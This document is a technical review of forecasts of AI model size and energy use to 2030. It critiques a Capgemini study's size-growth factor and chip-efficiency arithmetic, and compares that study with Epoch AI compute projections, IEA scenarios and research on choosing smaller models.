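Finally, the team noted speculation about a delay to GPT-5 and growing interest in efficient designs. They concluded that growth might slow, and that the average model would triple in size instead of continuing to grow exponentially.

The factor of three is therefore a judgement. The past trend implies a factor of 8, and the team chose a lower number because they expected a slowdown, but the evidence doesn't determine how much lower. A factor of 2 or 5 would fit the same reasoning.

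The 15-trillion-parameter limit does little to support any particular growth factor, because it applies to the largest possible model rather than the average one. The study's largest class would reach only 3.2 trillion parameters if it grew eightfold, and would have to grow 37-fold to reach the limit. Computing power also limits model size, as well as the supply of text. By the 6ND rule, training a model with 15 trillion parameters on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 8,000 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's main training run.

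The doubling depends on how one reads the catalogue. In the version online in 2026, the models listed for 2022 average 94 billion parameters, those for 2023 average 100 billion, and those for 2024 average 140 billion, a rise of about 50% in two years. The median, the size of the middle model when all are ranked, rose only from 13 billion to about 15 billion. The table shows where each reading would lead by 2030 if the trend continued. The last two rows are recalculations and do not come from the study.

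| Reading of the catalogue | Growth from 2022 to 2024 | Growth over six years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Average, as the Capgemini team calculated it | ×2 | ×8 |
| Average, from the 2026 version | ×1.5 | ×3.3 |
| Median, from the 2026 version | ×1.15 | ×1.5 |

On the second reading, tripling would roughly continue the trend without slowing. The trend also depends on the starting year. The models listed for 2021 average 253 billion parameters, so the average fell by 45% between 2021 and 2024.

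This doesn't prove that the team miscalculated. The catalogue has changed since January 2025, with new models and revised estimates, and the team may have grouped the models differently. But a few very large models dominate the average. The ten largest of the roughly 250 models listed for 2024 account for about two fifths of all the parameters.

Many of those sizes are guesses. The largest entry for 2024 is Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at 2.5 trillion parameters, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Thompson (2026), who compiles the catalogue, estimates the sizes of closed models from their prices, their test results, their makers' computing power and other clues. When he lists a model at 2 trillion parameters, he means between about 1 and 3 trillion. Some of his estimates have proved accurate. He listed Grok-3 and Grok-4, two models from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 3 trillion parameters months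 before Musk confirmed that figure in November 2025.

### How the factor drives the projected energy use

In the high-adoption scenario, use of chatbots and retrieval systems grows 10.1-fold, models triple in size, and each answer has three times as many tokens. Chips become 4.4 times as efficient. Energy use for these applications therefore grows by

10.1 × 3 × 3 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 20.6

Agents spread faster, by a factor of 13.9, so their energy use grows by

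13.9 × 3 × 3 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 28.4

The published figure for the whole company is 24.4, which lies between the two. The same arithmetic gives 6.7 to 8.5 for the intermediate scenario, where the published figure is 7.55, and 4.8 to 5.5 for steady ascent, where the published figure is 5.52. That last figure is just above the calculated range, but would fall within it if the calculation used 1.4 instead of 1.33 for output tokens.

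Because the factors multiply, the effect of a different size factor is easy to calculate. Desroches and colleagues did not run the high-adoption scenario with constant model sizes or with continued doubling, so the table shows results for those cases, calculated from their inputs. Of the company-wide figures, only the 24.4 is theirs.

| Growth in model size by 2030 | Energy for chat and retrieval | Energy for agents | Whole company |
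|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 (no growth) | ×6.9 | ×9.5 | ×8.1 |
| ×3 (the study's assumption) | ×20.6 | ×28.4 | ×24.4 |
| ×8 (doubling every two years) | ×55.0 | ×75.7 | ×65.1 |

Energy use would grow about eightfold even if models stayed the same size, because people would use AI roughly twelve times as much and get longer answers. The forecast increase would therefore be smaller without the size assumption, but still large. In the steady-ascent scenario, keeping model sizes constant would lower the index from 552 to 184, so energy use would less than double in six years.

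*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) concludes that institutions' electricity demand from AI could rise more than tenfold between 2026 and 2030. It attributes the rise to wider adoption, more computation, and workflows that turn one task into many requests.

If the 2,000 largest companies used 7.8 terawatt-hours in 2024, a 24.4-fold increase would bring them to about 190 terawatt-hours in 2030. The total would be 63 terawatt-hours if model sizes stayed constant and about 510 if they kept doubling.

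### How sensitive the result is to model size

The study tests the size assumption using the intermediate scenario. Lowering the size factor by 10% lowers the energy index from 755 to 680, and raising it by 10% raises the index to 831. The team concluded that the result depends heavily on model size and called for more attention to it, since providers disclose so little.

The result of this test was almost inevitable because energy in the model is proportional to the size factor, so a 10% change in one produces a 10% change in the other. The range tested is also far too narrow. The team varied the spread of agents much more widely, with yearly growth from 25% to 65%, and the index ran from 512 to 1,237. If model size in the intermediate scenario varied from no growth to tripling, the index would span a similarly wide range, from 378 to 1,133.

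Desroches and colleagues also suspect that the true effect of size is twice as strong, so that 10% more parameters would mean 20% more energy. They argue that each parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, so every added parameter needs double the memory and twice as many chips. This argument fails because the existing parameters also take two bytes each, so a model with 10% more parameters needs 10% more memory.

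The study's own figures provide a better argument for a stronger effect. Llama 405B has 51 times as many parameters as Llama 8B but uses 186 times as much energy per chat request. It occupies 35 times as many chip slices and takes about five times as long to answer. Between the 70B and 405B models, energy grows roughly as size to the power of 1.37. At that rate, a model three times as large would use 4.5 times as much energy, and the high-adoption index would be about 3,700 instead of 2,440.

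However, this steep rise depends on the assumption that each request has all the chips to itself until the answer is complete. Providers normally serve many requests on the same chips at once. In Pronk and Zhao's tests, energy per request grew almost in proportion to size once the chips were busy. For dense models, the study's simple proportional factor is therefore probably more accurate than the stronger effect its authors suspect.

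The team also calculated how efficient chips would have to become to cut the company's emissions by 90% from their 2024 level. Even with very efficient data centres and much cleaner electricity, chips would need to be 565 times as efficient by 2030 in the high-adoption scenario and 175 times in the intermediate one. The table with these results seems to have two sets of numbers swapped, since it gives the high-adoption scenario an energy index of 755 and the intermediate one 2,440, the reverse of the main results. Redoing the calculation with the main results shows that 565 and 175 are matched to the right scenarios, so the error does not affect the conclusion.

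### An error in the efficient scenarios

The efficient scenarios contain a more serious mistake. They depend on chips being 4.8 times as efficient as in the "do nothing" cases. The team assumed that 20% of requests would run on new kinds of chips, similar to those of Cerebras, that are 20 times as efficient as ordinary ones. Averaging the efficiencies gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8.

But efficiencies do not average this way. The 80% of requests that stay on ordinary chips still use 80% of the original energy. The other 20% use a twentieth of what they did before, or 1% of the original total. Energy use falls to 81%, so the real gain is 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.23. The figure of 20 is also doubtful, because it started as Cerebras's claim about speed, and a faster chip doesn't necessarily use less energy per answer.

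The 8-bit assumption has the same flaw on a smaller scale. If a fifth of requests need half as much hardware, the gain is a factor of 1.11, not the study's 1.2. Correcting both flaws would raise the index for limited growth from 30 to about 126, and the index for technological breakthrough from 402 to about 1,690. Energy use in the most frugal scenario would then rise by about a quarter instead of falling by 70%.

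In the published figures, energy use in 2030 is 18 times as high under steady ascent as under limited growth, although people use AI equally often in both. Better chips account for a factor of 4.8 and constant model sizes for a factor of 3, with small contributions from 8-bit precision and more efficient data centres. With the chip factor corrected to 1.23, keeping models from growing would save far more energy than anything else in the scenario.

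The supplement is also unclear about what the 4.8 refers to. One passage presents it as the total gain by 2030, which would make it barely better than the 4.4 in the "do nothing" cases. The summary table describes it as a gain on top of those cases. The published indices of 30 and 402 can be reproduced only by multiplying the two factors, for a total gain of 21.

### Doubts about the energy use in 2024

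Two other assumptions affect the study's estimate for 2024 much more than they affect its projected growth. The study multiplies the energy use of all three size classes by the same factor, so an error in the 2024 level mostly cancels out when the result is expressed as an index.

The first is that 85.8% of use goes to the largest class, which follows from assuming that GPT-4 gets six times as much use as the three Llama models combined. The factor of six comes from LangChain, which found that among customers of its own monitoring product, more than six times as many organizations used OpenAI as used Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. LangChain did not compare the number of requests. OpenAI also sold smaller models than GPT-4, and Ollama runs many models besides Llama. The team then applied this ratio to the Llama download counts, which measure neither organizations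 nor requests.

The study also treats every GPT-4 request as if it went to Llama 405B. By the end of 2024, many customers had moved to GPT-4o, which Erdil estimates at about 200 billion parameters. At that size, the study's method would give at most half as much energy per request. If GPT-4 belonged in the medium class, the company's total would fall from 3.9 gigawatt-hours to less than 0.4.

The second assumption is that each request has the chips to itself. The speeds in the study are those that a single customer sees, and the team attributed the hardware's full power use to that customer. If a provider served 20 people at once on the same chips at the same speed, each request would use a twentieth of the energy. The team also did not measure the speeds itself. It combined average speeds for Amazon, Google and Microsoft with the power use of A100 chips, though those companies may have been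 using other chips. The team lists such possible inconsistencies among the study's limitations.

Desroches and colleagues compared their results with other measurements. Their figure of 0.093 watt-hours for Llama 8B is close to the 0.082 and 0.104 watt-hours that Luccioni and colleagues had measured for two models of about 7 billion parameters. But another benchmark recorded 0.59 watt-hours for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a slower chip.

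The comparison is much weaker for the largest class, which accounts for nearly all of the company's energy. The closest measurement was 4 watt-hours for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. That lies between the study's figures for its medium and large classes, which differ by a factor of 11. Published estimates per request can differ by several orders of magnitude depending on what they count, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026). Providers' own later measurements give a better idea of the true level.

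The team also points out that its total of 7.8 terawatt-hours agrees with the International Energy Agency's forecast that AI data centres' consumption would rise from 7.3 terawatt-hours in 2023 to 70 in 2026. A steady growth rate would put consumption at about 15 terawatt-hours in 2024. The largest companies would account for half of that, and the general public, smaller companies and all training would share the rest. But this agreement is a weak test, because the Capgemini total could be several times lower and still be compatible with the agency's figure.

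### Total parameters as a measure of energy

Mixture-of-experts models raise a problem that does not cancel out, because it affects the growth factor itself. The *Models Table* lists their total parameters, which the team used to measure past growth. The team then assumed that energy use would rise in proportion, although Thompson himself notes that the cost of inference scales with active parameters. This difference does not appear in the study's reference models, because all three are dense Llama models.

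DeepSeek-V3 has nearly three times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V2, but training it took only 61% more compute per token. If energy per token in the high-adoption scenario also rose by 61% when models tripled in size, the index for 2030 would be about 1,310 instead of 2,440. The larger model would still need about three times as much memory, so the index would probably be somewhat higher than 1,310, especially for a provider with too few users to keep its chips busy.

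## 2024 to 2026: forecasts of training compute and the sizes they imply

The Capgemini team projected future model sizes from past ones. Forecasters can also start from training compute, which has grown much more steadily, and work out what size of model would make the best use of it. If frontier compute kept growing at its recent pace for six years, that size would grow by a factor of about 80 to 125 instead of tripling.

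The conversion is the formula behind the Chinchilla sizes, with r training tokens per parameter in place of 20:

N = √(C ÷ 6r)

The square root makes the size estimate less sensitive to errors in the compute forecast. If the forecast is four times too high, the estimate is only twice too high.

### Four limits on training compute

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of how large a training run could be by the end of the decade. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that pace would lead to runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI examined four constraints that might stop the trend and estimated the largest run that each would allow. The table gives its 80% confidence intervals. The last column, which is not from the study, converts them to model sizes at 20 tokens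 per parameter.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (operations) | Implied parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 9 to 50 trillion |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 13 to 130 trillion |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 29 to 200 trillion |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 22 trillion to 1.3 quadrillion |
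| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 160 to 910 trillion |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose training needed 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts on the same equipment. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the requirement by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. US data centres together drew an average of just over 20 gigawatts at the time, mostly for uses other than AI. Epoch AI thought the best-supplied company could probably gather about 8 gigawatts for one run by linking several sites.

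The range for data is the widest. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, some 30 times the largest known training set. Images and video could add roughly 400 trillion more. Nobody knows how many tokens of text an image is worth in training, and Epoch AI's guesses range from 2 to 290 per image.

Latency limits model size because training has to finish one batch of text before it can start the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, forward and then back, and Epoch AI calculated that this takes at least about 110 microseconds per layer, however many chips share the work. A larger model has more layers and also needs more batches, so it takes longer to train. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model that could finish training within nine months would have around 700 trillion parameters. This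 figure is optimistic because it counts only the delays inside a single server. Even so, a developer would reach the other limits well before this one.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power was likely to run short first, followed by chips. It did not try to settle whether any company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

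### Later forecasts and the trend in 2026

A year later Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. They expected compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year while leading chips became 40% more efficient each year. They also expected training runs to lengthen more slowly than before, by 10% to 20% a year, which would leave developers less scope to save power by spreading the work over a longer period. On these assumptions, power demand would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. They did not model in detail whether the grid could meet that demand.

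In September 2025, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projected that the largest training runs would use about 10²⁹ operations if trends continued, on clusters costing more than $100 billion. Google DeepMind, which trains such models, commissioned the work. The projection is half the 2024 figure, a small difference over several years of exponential growth.

The trend has held so far. In December 2026 Our World in Data reported that training compute for notable AI models of all kinds had grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI estimates fivefold annual growth since 2020 for frontier language models. The highest estimate for any model is now 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is 25 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, released 26 months earlier, or 4.4-fold growth a year. The true record could be higher, because about half of the notable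 models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

If training compute grows by a factor of 4.3 to 5 each year, the largest run would pass 10²⁹ operations in the second half of 2029. OpenAI's next increase in hardware fits this pace. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, Huang says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 are due to come online for what comes next.

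There are two reasons to expect slower growth before 2030. The first is that training runs may stop getting longer. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year and at that rate would reach nine months in about 2027. It may have stopped growing already, since Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the full report behind the September 2025 forecast, says that frontier runs seem to have settled at around two months. Without longer runs, fivefold growth in compute a year would fall to about 3.6-fold.

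The other reason is that training runs are growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, a single frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it ran, and that installed power was growing 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year and runs lengthened by 10% a year, the largest run would need about 75% of the world's AI computing power by 2030. If training compute grew fourfold and runs lengthened by 20% a year, it would need only 16%. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the company with the most chips could devote between 16% and 40% of the world total to one run. Fourfold growth is therefore possible until 2030, but fivefold growth would probably have to slow unless chip production sped up.

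Neither problem rules out 10²⁹ operations. Training compute has to grow only about threefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level to reach that figure by the end of 2030.

### The size that 10²⁹ operations implies

At 20 tokens per parameter, the best size for a model trained with 10²⁹ operations is √(10²⁹ ÷ 120), or about 29 trillion parameters. The training data would come to 580 trillion tokens, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the text on the indexed web.

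This is nearly twice the theoretical maximum of 15 trillion parameters in the Capgemini study, which followed from a supply of 300 trillion tokens. But a shortage of text doesn't really set a maximum size. A developer with 10²⁹ operations and only 300 trillion tokens could put the remaining compute into a larger model:

N = 10²⁹ ÷ (6 × 300 trillion) ≈ 56 trillion parameters

A cap on data thus makes the implied model larger, but also less efficient, with only 5.4 tokens per parameter. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, going from 15 to 56 trillion parameters would reduce the penalty for limited size by 36% and leave the penalty for limited data unchanged.

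A developer in this position might prefer to generate more data. Epoch AI roughly estimated that producing synthetic training text of sufficient quality would take about as much compute as training on it. That would leave half of the 10²⁹ operations for training, and the best model size at the Chinchilla ratio would be 20 trillion parameters.

Over six years, training compute would grow about 6,300-fold at 4.3-fold a year and 15,600-fold at fivefold a year. Under the same conversion, model size grows with the square root of compute, so it would increase about 80-fold or 125-fold. Multiplying the size of Llama 3.1 405B by these factors gives 32 to 51 trillion parameters in 2030.

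Parameter counts grew at roughly this rate over the long run. An earlier article from Our World in Data found that they had doubled about every year since 2010, which would multiply them by 64 over six years. But that trend covers all kinds of AI models and starts when they were tiny. It also includes the years when developers followed the Kaplan law and made their language models too large.

Epoch AI forecasts compute and gives no headline figure for model size in 2030. Its 2024 study uses three sizes as steps in its calculations: 25 trillion parameters, the best size for 500 trillion tokens of web text; 16 trillion, in an example about how fast data centres can exchange updates during training; and the 700 trillion set by latency. Erdil forecast the size of frontier models, but only until about 2028.

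### More tokens for each parameter

Developers no longer keep close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3.1 405B had 39 tokens per parameter, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had 214. The last three models in Epoch AI's dataset with a known ratio are DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and EXAONE 4.0 from South Korea's LG. They have between 400 and 484 tokens per active parameter, at least 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

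Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, gives the latest trend. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. One reason is heavy use, which favors small models trained for longer. Another is the spread of mixture-of-experts designs, which keep the number of active parameters low.

The table shows how the ratio changes the model that 10²⁹ operations would produce.

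| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 (data capped at 300 trillion) | 56 trillion | 300 trillion |
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 29 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 39 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 21 trillion | 810 trillion |
| 100 | 13 trillion | 1.3 quadrillion |
| 400 (DeepSeek-V3) | 6.5 trillion | 2.6 quadrillion |

At 100 tokens per parameter, the model has 13 trillion parameters, less than half as many as at the Chinchilla ratio. Raising the ratio to 400 tokens per parameter halves the size again. But the training data would then be several times the text on the indexed web, so the developer would have to repeat text, use images and video, or generate most of the data.

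A high ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't by itself slow the growth of models. If developers used 100 tokens per parameter in both 2024 and 2030, every model would be smaller than at the Chinchilla ratio, but sizes would still grow 80- to 125-fold. Growth is slower only if the ratio rises over the period. If it rose from 20 in 2024 to 100 in 2030, sizes would grow 36- to 56-fold.

If the ratio of training tokens to parameters kept growing 3.1-fold a year until 2030, the growth factor for model size would fall to between 2.7 and 4.2. That range happens to include the tripling in the Capgemini scenario, but it requires an implausible amount of data. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens in mid-2024, and the largest in 2030 would need 36 to 56 quadrillion. That is about two to three times the upper end of Epoch AI's range for the data available.

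Projecting from the growth of datasets gives a more plausible figure. Epoch AI finds that training sets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. If that continues while compute grows 4.3- to 5-fold a year, active parameters must grow 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year to use up the compute. Over six years, active parameters would grow 16- to 40-fold, and datasets would reach nearly 6 quadrillion tokens. But Epoch AI expects the growth of human-written data to slow, since frontier runs could use up the public supply before 2030. Unless synthetic data filled the gap, developers would have to put more of their compute into larger models or other kinds of training.

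All of these figures are for active parameters, because those determine training compute. A mixture-of-experts model can have fewer active parameters than a dense model trained with the same compute, but more parameters in total. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter, and the ratios for Kimi K2 are 484 and 15.5. Scaled up to 10²⁹ operations with the same proportions, DeepSeek-V3 would have 6.5 trillion active parameters and about 117 trillion in total. The Chinchilla ratio implies 29 trillion parameters for a dense model, so the active count would be less than a quarter of that and the total four times as high.

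Developers might not keep those proportions. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI set mixture-of-experts models aside because researchers did not yet understand their scaling laws well. It noted that if the number of tokens followed the total parameter count, such models could exhaust the supply of data at a tenth of the compute or less.

### Compute for reinforcement learning

The conversion also assumes that all training compute goes into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. But developers now use a growing share of it for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in all later stages. Around September 2024, developers found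 ways to make reinforcement learning for reasoning much more productive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that the later stages could soon use as much compute as pre-training.

Spending part of the compute on reinforcement learning has a modest direct effect on model size. At the Chinchilla ratio, the best size for a budget of 10²⁹ operations is 29 trillion parameters if all of it goes to pretraining, 20 trillion if half goes to reinforcement learning, and 14 trillion if three quarters does.

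The indirect effect may be larger, because reinforcement learning gives developers a reason to choose a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques let a developer use a tenth of the pre-training compute for the same performance. By the Chinchilla conversion, that means a model about a third of the size. Larger models are also harder to train this way, since they must generate many attempts at each task and every experiment costs more. Epoch AI thinks pressure from competitors led OpenAI to apply as much reinforcement learning as it could to a smaller model. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

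Other sources describe the same change. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that pre-training had hardly grown since GPT-4, except for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon withdrew. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a very large run would have occupied most companies' chips for months and forced them to train across several data centres, which is less efficient, while reasoning training offered similar gains for far less compute. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* found that AI companies were still concentrating on reinforcement learning.

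This saving probably delayed the growth in compute without ending it. While reinforcement learning was a small part of the total, a developer could triple it without raising the total much, but once it makes up half, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra now has the highest compute estimate of any model.

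The size implied for GPT-6 Astra depends heavily on the assumptions. If all of its estimated compute had gone into pre-training at 20 tokens per parameter, the conversion would give 2.8 trillion parameters. If half the compute had gone into reinforcement learning and pre-training had used 100 tokens per parameter, it would give 0.9 trillion active parameters. Neither number is an estimate of the model's real size.

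### Memory and speed when serving a model

A company that can train a very large model still has to serve it quickly enough. Chips in the same rack or pod exchange data over fast links, so a model that fits within one such group can produce tokens quickly. If the model is spread over several groups, data has to cross slower links for every token, and users wait longer. The memory of one group, or at most a few, therefore limits total parameters in practice.

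Nvidia's current NVL72 racks link 72 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or about 14 terabytes per rack. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 29 trillion parameters takes up 29 terabytes, so it would fill more than two racks before storing any data about users' conversations. The scaled-up DeepSeek-V3, with 117 trillion parameters, would fill more than eight. Using 4 bits per parameter would halve the memory each model needs.

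This hardware lags behind the model sizes that companies can train. According to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the NVL72 racks suit mixture-of-experts models with many trillions of total parameters, which would have been the best size for the compute of 2024. For the compute available in 2026, the best size is tens of trillions. Google's Ironwood chips can serve models of that size efficiently, and both Google and Anthropic are getting them in 2026. Nvidia's equivalent, a system of 576 linked chips, won't be available in large enough numbers until late 2028 or 2029. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of brief posts on the same forum, concludes that OpenAI will be unable to match its rivals' total parameter counts until then, unless it gets other chips.

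These are one forum writer's inferences from hardware specifications and delivery plans, and companies may find ways to serve large models on several racks. But Nesov also points out in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that most of the cost of serving comes from active parameters and stored conversation data, so extra total parameters add little cost as long as they fit in memory. He therefore expects the largest models to be at least about as big as the hardware comfortably allows. If he is right, a lack of memory will delay models with tens of trillions of total parameters at some companies until about 2029, but such models will be practical for most leading developers by 2030.

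## 2024 to 2026: what other energy scenarios assume about model size

Few forecasts of AI's electricity use start from the size of models. Desroches and colleagues say that other projections leave out model size, and this is true of the best-known one, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) starts its projection from server shipments.

Some later studies take model size into account, but in different ways from Capgemini. *Small is Sufficient* (Da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if people chose differently among existing models. *Green AI Carbon Optimizer* (Chen, Gao and Zou, 2026) assumes that new models grow by a fixed percentage each year. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) holds size constant and estimates how far the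 energy per request could fall.

| Study | What stands for model size | Business as usual | Least efficient case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Nothing; the model counts servers | Efficiency keeps improving; 950 TWh for all data centres in 2030 | None |
| da Silva Barros and colleagues | The sizes of existing models for each task | People keep using today's mix of models | Everyone uses the best model; +111% |
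| Chen and colleagues | Yearly growth in parameters | Size doubles every year | The same; 1,436 TWh for AI in 2030 |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Three models with 253 to 671 billion parameters | Current models, chips and software | A tenth of requests are long; 1.7 GWh a day per billion requests |

### Schneider Electric and the IEA

In December 2024, Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment for data centres, published a projection of AI's electricity use by Rémi Paccou and Fons Wijnhoven. They used system dynamics, which simulates how quantities affect one another through feedback loops. In their scenario of unrestrained growth, "Abundance Without Boundaries", AI's electricity use rises from about 100 TWh in 2025 to 1,370 TWh in 2035, compared with 785 TWh in "Sustainable AI". Because these totals combine changes in demand, efficiency and infrastructure, one can't derive from them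 a growth factor for model size to compare with Capgemini's.

The IEA's method is simpler. It calculates servers' future electricity use from the IT industry's projections of server shipments. The most important input is the number of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In the Base Case of April 2026, yearly accelerator shipments grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. Over the same period, the electricity use of AI-focused data centres more than triples, to about 465 TWh, and that of all data centres roughly doubles, from 485 to 950 TWh. A year earlier, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected almost the same total for 2030, 945 TWh.

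With this method, larger models do not by themselves increase electricity use. A busy server draws roughly the same power whichever model it runs. If dense models tripled in size and the number of servers stayed the same, the servers would produce about a third as many tokens. Larger models would raise total electricity use only if companies bought more servers than the industry expects. Capgemini's method instead starts from the number of requests and assumes there will be enough hardware to answer them.

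Hardware supply therefore provides a check on Capgemini's figures. According to the IEA, production of high-end memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, which would use about 220 TWh a year if they ran continuously. In Capgemini's high-adoption scenario, the 2,000 largest companies use about 190 TWh in 2030, two fifths of what the IEA expects for all AI-focused data centres. This is high but possible. If model size kept doubling every two years, the same companies would need about 510 TWh, more than the IEA's total, and manufacturers would have to make far more chips than they now plan to.

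None of the IEA's four cases assumes that efficiency stops improving. They differ most in 2035:

- The Lift-Off Case exceeds 1,700 TWh, about 45% more than the Base Case, because people adopt AI faster and supply bottlenecks ease.
- The High Efficiency Case reaches about 970 TWh, over 15% less than the Base Case, with the same demand for AI.
- The Headwinds Case levels off at around 700 TWh because adoption is slower and local bottlenecks delay construction.

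The IEA considers model size only in its High Efficiency Case, where "rightsizing models" is one measure alongside more efficient models and moving some computing closer to users. The saving is small compared with Capgemini's factor of three, but the IEA measures it against a Base Case that already includes large efficiency gains.

In another IEA example, the same 70-billion-parameter model uses about 0.05 watt-hours of chip electricity for a short text answer and about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much, when it works as an agent and reasons at length. The agent figure is a rough estimate based on four to six calls to the model per task, but even if it were far off, usage would still affect electricity use much more than tripling the parameters would.

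### Choosing among existing models

Da Silva Barros, Giroire and two co-authors, of Université Côte d'Azur and the French research agency CNRS, studied what they call model selection. They covered the task types with more than 100 million downloads each on Hugging Face, which together make up 97% of the site's downloads. These include text generation, translation, speech recognition and image classification. They also added a few narrower tasks, such as writing code and mathematical reasoning.

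For each task, the study selected two models from a public benchmark. The best model has the highest score. The efficient model has the highest score per parameter among models that score within 5% of the best. For some tasks no smaller model came that close, so the study accepted a larger drop, of up to about 18%.

| Task | Efficient model | Best model | Loss of score | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
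| Text generation | 8 billion | 73 billion | under 5% | 77% |
| Translation | 738 million | 11 billion | 0.3% | 75% |
| Code generation | 7 billion | 33 billion | 1% | 64% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 7 billion | 14 billion | 18% | 36% |
| Image generation | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6% | 18% |

On average across all tasks, the efficient model uses 65.8% less energy than the best one and scores 3.9% lower. The savings are largest for mature tasks, where developers have had time to make small models that work nearly as well as large ones.

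Many people don't use the best model, so the saving available in practice is smaller. The researchers estimated each model's use from downloads or, for closed models, website visits. They then calculated what would happen if everyone using a model larger than the efficient one switched to it. Energy use would fall by 27.8%, with savings of 1% to 98% on single tasks. The average score would rise by 4% because some popular models are both larger and worse than the efficient one. People keep using them out of habit or because they know the name.

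The study projects three scenarios for inference:

- Under business as usual, people keep the present mix of models, and electricity use follows a US report on data centres.
- In the "sobriety" scenario, everyone using a larger model switches to the efficient one, and energy use is 27.8% lower.
- In the pessimistic scenario, everyone switches to the best model, and energy use is 111.2% higher.

The switch happens during 2025, and the percentages then stay the same. Using efficient models ("sobriety") would save 31.9 TWh worldwide in 2025 and 106 TWh in 2028. These savings imply that inference would use about 380 TWh in 2028 under business as usual, 275 TWh with efficient models and 800 TWh with the best ones.

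No model grows in any of these scenarios. The best text model has 73 billion parameters in 2028, the same as at the start. The 111% increase happens once, as people move to larger models that already exist, and all further growth in energy use comes from people using AI more. In Capgemini's scenario, every model in use grows and the shares of small, medium and large models stay the same. Both could happen together. If everyone moved to the best model and all models then tripled in size, energy use would be about 6.3 times as high for the same number of requests, assuming energy rises in proportion to size.

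Using the best model instead of the efficient one takes 2.9 times as much energy, so the choice of model matters about as much as Capgemini's tripling. Customers can also change which model they use without waiting for providers.

The 27.8% is less reliable than it looks, however, because Da Silva Barros and colleagues weighted each task's percentage saving by downloads. Calculating the saving in total energy requires weighting by energy use instead. Suppose two tasks have the same number of downloads. One uses 10 units of energy and could save 10%, and the other uses 1 unit and could save 80%. The average weighted by downloads is 45%, but total energy use would fall by only 16%. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many requests a model answers.

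The 111% may be too low for chatbots, because many people were already using something larger than the best text model in the study's comparison, an open model with 73 billion parameters, before the scenario began. OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which the researchers count among those with hundreds of billions of parameters, were already drawing more than three billion visits a month.

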